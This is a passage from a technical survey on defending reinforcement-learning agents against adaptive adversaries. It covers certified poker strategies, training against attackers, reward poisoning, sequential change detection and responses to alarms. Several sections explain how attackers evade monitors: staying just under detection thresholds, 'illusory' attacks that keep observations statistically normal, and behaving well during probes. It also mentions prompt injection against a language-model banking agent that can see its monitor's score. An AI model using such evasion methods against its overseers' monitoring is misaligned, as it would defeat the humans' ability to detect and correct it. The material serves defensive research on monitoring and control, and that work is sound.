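The full result requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every move with at least some minimum probability. Without one, the agent can restrict itself to the moves the equilibrium uses, but it then can't exploit mistakes when doing so requires other moves. Müller and colleagues restricted their agent this way in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. In matches of 1,000 rounds, it lost to neither the equilibrium strategy nor a standard learner. It eventually exploited two flawed opponents almost as well as the standard learner did, but against a third it gained only slightly more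 than the equilibrium strategy did.

### Certifying a strategy before using it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use restricted responses but check the worst case of each one before playing it. Their July 2026 method works as follows:

1. Start with the equilibrium strategy and count the opponent's actions in each kind of situation.
2. At set points in the match, look for actions that the opponent clearly uses more or less often than an equilibrium player would. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the chance of any false detection during a match is at most about 5%.
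3. Build a cautious model from these differences and compute restricted responses to it for several values of p.
4. Calculate exactly how much the most damaging opponent could win against each response, and play only a response that stays within a chosen limit.

A mistaken model can make the agent miss an opportunity, but it can't raise the expected loss in any hand above the limit, apart from a small numerical error. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own every hand.

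Li and Huang tested the method, with the limit set to 0.15 chips a hand, on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand towards the end of 800-hand matches. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy from the start would have gained 1.169, so the tested agent missed over 80% of the possible gain because it played cautiously and needed time to learn. Another agent modelled opponents in the same way but played a full best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but could have lost 2.04 chips a hand to the worst opponent.

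In the most relevant test, the opponent played far from equilibrium in many decisions until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the most damaging reply. With a limit on its expected loss, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand in the hardest of five runs, or about 7 chips over the 800-hand match. Without the limit, it lost 1.25 chips a hand, or about 1,000 in total. The guarantee is looser than this result, since a limit of 0.15 chips a hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over the match.

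The agent also misses many opportunities. Against 12 opponents that made small errors across many decisions, it found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made serious mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the agent gained nothing because the situations where they made them arose too rarely.

An exact certificate covers every strategy the opponent could use, so it requires a game small enough to solve. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual calculation, which visits the whole game tree. This takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but two-player limit Texas hold'em has around 10^18 states. A trained attacker cannot replace the exact calculation because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a strategy that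 exceeds the limit could appear to be within it.

A certificate also covers only the game the developers modelled. A complete search would find a backdoor triggered by an opponent's legal moves, but not one triggered by something missing from the model. The certificate would no longer apply if the order of turns changed, as it did in one of the MiniCAGE tests.

These guarantees also require a game between two players with directly opposed interests. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may not be safe. In a version of Chicken from Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), the agent's mixed equilibrium strategy is to swerve 90% of the time. It then loses an average of 1.9 to an opponent that always drives straight, whereas always swerving would limit the loss to 1. Ganzfried's alternative assumes that, with a chosen probability, the opponent tries to hurt the agent, and that it otherwise pursues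 its own interests.

### Training against a population

When a task is too large to solve, developers can train the agent against a wider range of opponents, though without a guarantee. The mixed MiniCAGE agent, for example, did better than the B-line specialist against Meander but worse against B-line.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against varied opponents also protects an agent from newly trained attackers (*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*). They trained each agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, with the agent and opponents taking turns to learn. They then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

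In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents that had trained against themselves for 25 million. Attackers also eventually beat agents trained with 80 opponents on average, but needed almost twice as many steps. Training 81 policies instead of one took about 2 billion steps in total, so this defence added far more training steps for the developers than for the attackers.

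Protection took less training in Simple Push, where one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for. Two opponents were enough, which required three times the usual amount of training, and larger populations brought no clear benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest this is because the game has only a few broad strategies.

They argue that this training can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if developers restrict how often outsiders can use the agent, since an attacker may then be unable to practise enough against it. The protection is weaker if an attacker can get a copy of the agent. In Go, KataGo was also still vulnerable to new attackers after repeated rounds of attack and defence.

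### Training with false rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies the same idea to false rewards. The agent in this paper reads a record of its recent actions and rewards before choosing its next action. Its network is frozen, but an attacker can still mislead it after release by falsifying the rewards in the record.

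The researchers trained the agent on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to falsify rewards in ways that reduced the agent's true return, while the agent learned to pick the best action despite the false rewards. This method requires somebody to supply the correct actions during training.

In one test, the agent chose among five options 500 times, and the attacker could falsify 40% of the rewards. The table gives the reward the agent missed by not always choosing the best option, so lower is better. A simple attacker changes the reward for each option by a fixed amount, while a reactive attacker's changes also depend on what the agent has done so far in the episode.

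| Agent | No attack | Simple attacker | Reactive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against simple attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against reactive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against simple attackers reduces performance only slightly when there is no attack, and on these figures it is a net benefit if such attackers appear in more than about 4% of episodes. But it offers no clear protection against reactive attackers, since the difference between 88.1 and 97.9 is well within the margin of error. Training against reactive attackers protects against both kinds, but reduces performance more when there is no attack. If reactive attackers are the only threat, this training is a net benefit when they appear in more than about 13% of episodes.

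Defensive training reduced performance without an attack more in a task where the agent had to find the better of two goals on a grid. Average reward fell from 307 to 267. When each type of agent faced attackers trained to target it, the defended agent received 242 and the undefended one 144. In this task, defensive training increases average reward only if attacks occur in more than about 29% of episodes.

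These break-even points may be too favourable to the defence. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each defended agent against attackers from a different training run, so none had adapted to that agent. An attacker trained against the finished agent might do more damage. Training against false rewards also does not guarantee protection against an opponent that changes its moves instead.

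## Noticing after deployment that the adversary has changed

Cautious training limits how much the agent loses per episode after the adversary switches, but the losses continue until somebody notices. Operators can monitor returns, which are the easiest data to interpret because a fall in returns is the damage itself, but returns are noisy and may arrive late. Opponents' moves can reveal a change before it does any harm, if the operators know how those opponents used to play. Operators can also check state transitions to see whether the environment still responds to the agent's actions as it did in training. BehaviorGuard instead monitors the agent's own choices.

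### A sequential test

If operators run an ordinary significance test every day, chance alone will eventually produce a false alarm. A sequential test lets them check after every episode without this problem.

Suppose an agent won 80% of its training episodes, and the operators want to know whether it now wins only 50%. After each episode they add a log-likelihood ratio to a running score. This is the logarithm of the result's probability at the new win rate divided by its probability at the old one:

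- Win: ln(0.5 / 0.8) ≈ −0.47
- Loss: ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ +0.92

The score falls by an average of 0.19 per episode while the agent still wins 80% of episodes, and rises by an average of 0.22 per episode if the win rate has dropped to 50%.

The operators raise the alarm when the score reaches ln 1000, or about 6.9. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test runs. This is because the likelihood ratio then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars.

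If the win rate has dropped, the score takes about 6.9 / 0.22 ≈ 31 episodes to reach the threshold. The last result usually pushes the score slightly past the threshold. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proves a general bound for such tests, which gives an average of no more than 35 episodes here.

The 0.22 is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one probability distribution, P, from another, Q:

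KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero only if P and Q are identical. The closer it is to zero, the longer a test takes.

During the 31 episodes, the agent loses about 15 times instead of 6. Nine extra losses may be acceptable in a video game, but the test is useless where one failure is fatal, because even if the agent loses every episode, the alarm goes off only at the eighth loss. The same problem arises when failures are rarer. If an agent used to fail once in 10,000 episodes and now fails once in 100, the first failure adds only 4.6 to the score, so the alarm goes off at the second failure at the earliest. A lower threshold could set off the alarm at the first failure, but not before it.

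Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the win rate drops to 70%, even a test designed for that rate needs about 245 episodes, during which the agent has about 25 extra losses. A patient attacker can therefore do more damage before the alarm than an aggressive one. Gauthier and colleagues, who monitored a player's moves in a simulated soccer game, also found that halving the size of the deviation roughly quadrupled the detection time.

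Operators rarely know the new win rate in advance. A test designed to detect a drop to 50% will probably miss a drop to 70%, because at that rate the score falls by an average of 0.05 per episode. An attacker who knows the test can probably avoid ever setting off the alarm by keeping the agent's win rate just above 66%. A mixture test avoids this problem by averaging the likelihood ratios for many possible new rates. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculated that the best attack in one robot task could cause 13.7 extra failures over 100 episodes against a mixture test, compared with 35.2 against a test for a single new rate.

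### When the switch could come at any time

The 31-episode figure assumes that the test starts when the adversary switches. If the agent first plays 1,000 normal episodes, the score falls to about −193, and after the switch it takes about 900 episodes to reach the threshold.

The usual solution is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It never lets the score fall below zero:

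new score = max(0, old score + log-likelihood ratio)

The delay is then about 31 episodes, no matter when the adversary switches. But a false alarm can occur after each return to zero, so one will happen eventually. With a threshold of 6.9, false alarms are at least 1,000 episodes apart on average. Doubling the threshold to 13.8 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the first 1,000 episodes below 1 in 1,000, but also doubles the delay to about 62 episodes.

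Real returns can be much harder to monitor than a known win rate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the reward halfway through. They compared three ways of processing the returns before testing them for a change. The table gives averages over three training runs.

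| Data the detector used | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run only) | 0 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of the smoothed returns | 251 | 11 |

The shortest detection delay, 104 episodes with smoothed returns, could easily be a coincidence, because that detector raised 298 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67. The 251-episode delay is better evidence, because that detector's false alarms were about 1,900 episodes apart. The agents were still learning, which makes returns less stable, so a frozen policy may be easier to monitor.

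A change can also fail to show up in the data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) considers robots with a weakened joint that their current task doesn't use. No amount of watching such a robot work will reveal the fault, so the method has the robot make test movements. Across six simulated robots, it detected between 16.5% and 99.5% of the faults. An opponent can similarly hide a new strategy by saving it for situations the agent rarely encounters.

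*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) schedules regular probing episodes in which the agent acts at random, and tests the resulting rewards and state transitions for changes. By the paper's calculation, the detector in a leading earlier method could not go off before about 10^19 episodes. However, random actions could be dangerous on a real robot, and an adaptive attacker who recognises a probe can behave normally until it ends.

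### Illusory attacks

An attacker who controls what the agent observes can try to keep the observations looking normal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022; presented at ICLR 2024) trains attackers to reduce the agent's return while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked observations below a limit. It calls an attack perfect if the divergence is zero. No test that uses only the agent's observations and actions can detect a perfect attack better than guessing, however much data it has.

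They illustrate this with a one-step task that has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses an action, and its average return is 1. An attacker who always shows it the wrong state reduces the return to 0 but also swaps how often the agent sees each state. The KL divergence between the original and swapped frequencies is about 0.23, so a sequential test with a threshold of 6.9 would detect the attack after about 30 episodes.

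To stay hidden, the attacker shows the wrong state every time the true state is the rarer one, but only half the time when it is the commoner one. The agent then sees the commoner state with its normal frequency:

1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3

Its average return is now 1/6, so concealment has reduced the damage the attacker does. If the two states were equally likely, concealment would not reduce the damage, because an attacker that always showed the wrong state would still show each state half the time. More generally, there is no trade-off between damage and concealment if the most damaging attack produces observations with their normal frequencies, if nobody is monitoring the agent, or if the attacker can finish before a test has enough data.

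A reliable record of returns would expose even the perfect attack in this example, because the average falls from 1 to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no such record after deployment and must judge its success from observations the attacker controls. Operators therefore need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the agent's sensors.

The researchers also attacked frozen agents in four simulated control tasks. Their detector had learned how states follow one another in normal runs, and a CUSUM rule turned its anomaly scores into alarms. They set the rule to flag about 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the agents' average returns, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets.

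| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attacks could change the observations more than the other attacks. They showed the agent a mirror image of its true starting position, then a realistic simulated run from there. The agent responded sensibly to the simulated run while the real system went out of control.

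The trade-off almost disappears in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, probably because a few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the perfect attack did only about 16% as much damage as the ordinary one.

These detection rates may be too favourable to the attacker, because the learned attacks were tuned to this detector's sensitivity. Another detector might catch more of them. A detector that normally flags 3.1% of episodes has only about a 0.2% chance of raising no alarms in 200 independent episodes, so the 0% rate on HalfCheetah is itself suspicious. Operators should therefore also investigate when false alarms stop.

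Ten graduate-level students watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 81% of clips with an ordinary attack as different, but only 32% of clips with an illusory attack, compared with 34% of clips with no attack. The study was small, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. People who know a system well and can watch it for longer might do better.

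### Testing whether the environment reacts to the agent's strategy

Operators can't tell from detecting a change alone whether the new behaviour is aimed at their agent. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) classify environments by how they react to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its moves. A friendly environment uses information about the strategy to raise the agent's payoff, a hostile one uses it to lower the payoff, and an indifferent one doesn't react.

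Ortega and Legg's example is a machine with two arms, one of which pays out in each round. One player tosses a coin to pick an arm in each of 1,000 rounds. Another pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times. Both use each arm about equally often, but the second player is predictable. By Ortega and Legg's formula, the coin-tosser wins half the time on every machine they consider. The predictable player wins about 72% of rounds on the friendly machine, 50% on the indifferent one and 13% on the most hostile one.

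This suggests looking only at the rounds in which the agent made a particular move, and testing whether the environment's behaviour in those rounds still depends on the agent's strategy. For example, when the agent pulls the first arm, the indifferent machine pays out 40% of the time under either strategy. The most hostile machine pays out 40% of the time if the agent chose the arm by tossing a coin, but 8% if the agent was certain to pull it. The move is the same in both cases, so the hostile machine must have some information about the strategy.

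To run this test, operators would have to alternate between at least two policies without telling the opponent, and use each long enough for the opponent to react. A single frozen policy won't work because its strategy never varies. A fixed attacker such as B-line counts as indifferent under this definition, so a negative result doesn't mean the environment is safe.

### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to stop the agent. Singh tested this with a language-model agent that carried out simulated banking tasks while an attacker planted instructions in the data it read. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Without monitoring, the agent committed an average of 12 security violations in 24 tasks. A mixture test that stopped the agent permanently at the first alarm reduced the average to 3.81 and raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

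However, the agent also completed fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, the drop in tasks alone would have reduced the violations to about 6. The rest of the improvement came from a lower rate of violations while the agent was running. The monitor could not undo the violations that came before the alarm.

Switching to a safe policy keeps the service running. In poker, Li and Huang's agent plays its equilibrium strategy unless it has confirmed a weakness in the opponent. Outside such games, a safe policy may be hard to find. An aircraft, for example, can't stop where it is, as a warehouse robot can. Using the fallback too readily also leaves a working agent unused. When Nguyen and Huynh made their method disregard weak evidence about a fault, it used the fallback in 64% of cases instead of 15%. Yet its predicted minimum returns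 were still too high in 27% of cases, down from 29%.

Operators can also hand control to a person after an alarm. But if attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, as with backdoor detectors, and the person may learn to ignore them. The person also needs a separate source of information, such as a second camera. If an illusory attack has altered the agent's video feed, someone watching the same feed may wrongly dismiss the alarm.

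Retraining makes sense if the environment has changed on its own or a new fixed attacker has appeared. DARLING, for example, restarts learning after each alarm. But an adaptive attacker can exploit retraining by choosing what the agent sees while it learns, either to plant a backdoor or to teach it habits that the attacker will later punish. Operators should treat a retrained agent as a new one and test it against newly trained attackers before release.

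The response to an alarm can give an attacker a reason to set it off. If an alarm stops the agent permanently, an attacker may be able to shut down the service with a few strange moves. If the agent returns to normal after a quiet period, the attacker can behave well until then and switch again. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players in a repeated game switch to a punishing strategy once a statistical test indicates that somebody has broken an agreement. This can deter an opponent whom the punishment would hurt, but not one who wants the agent out of action. Operators should also test the fallback policy against trained attackers, because anybody who can set off the alarm can choose to face the fallback instead of the agent.
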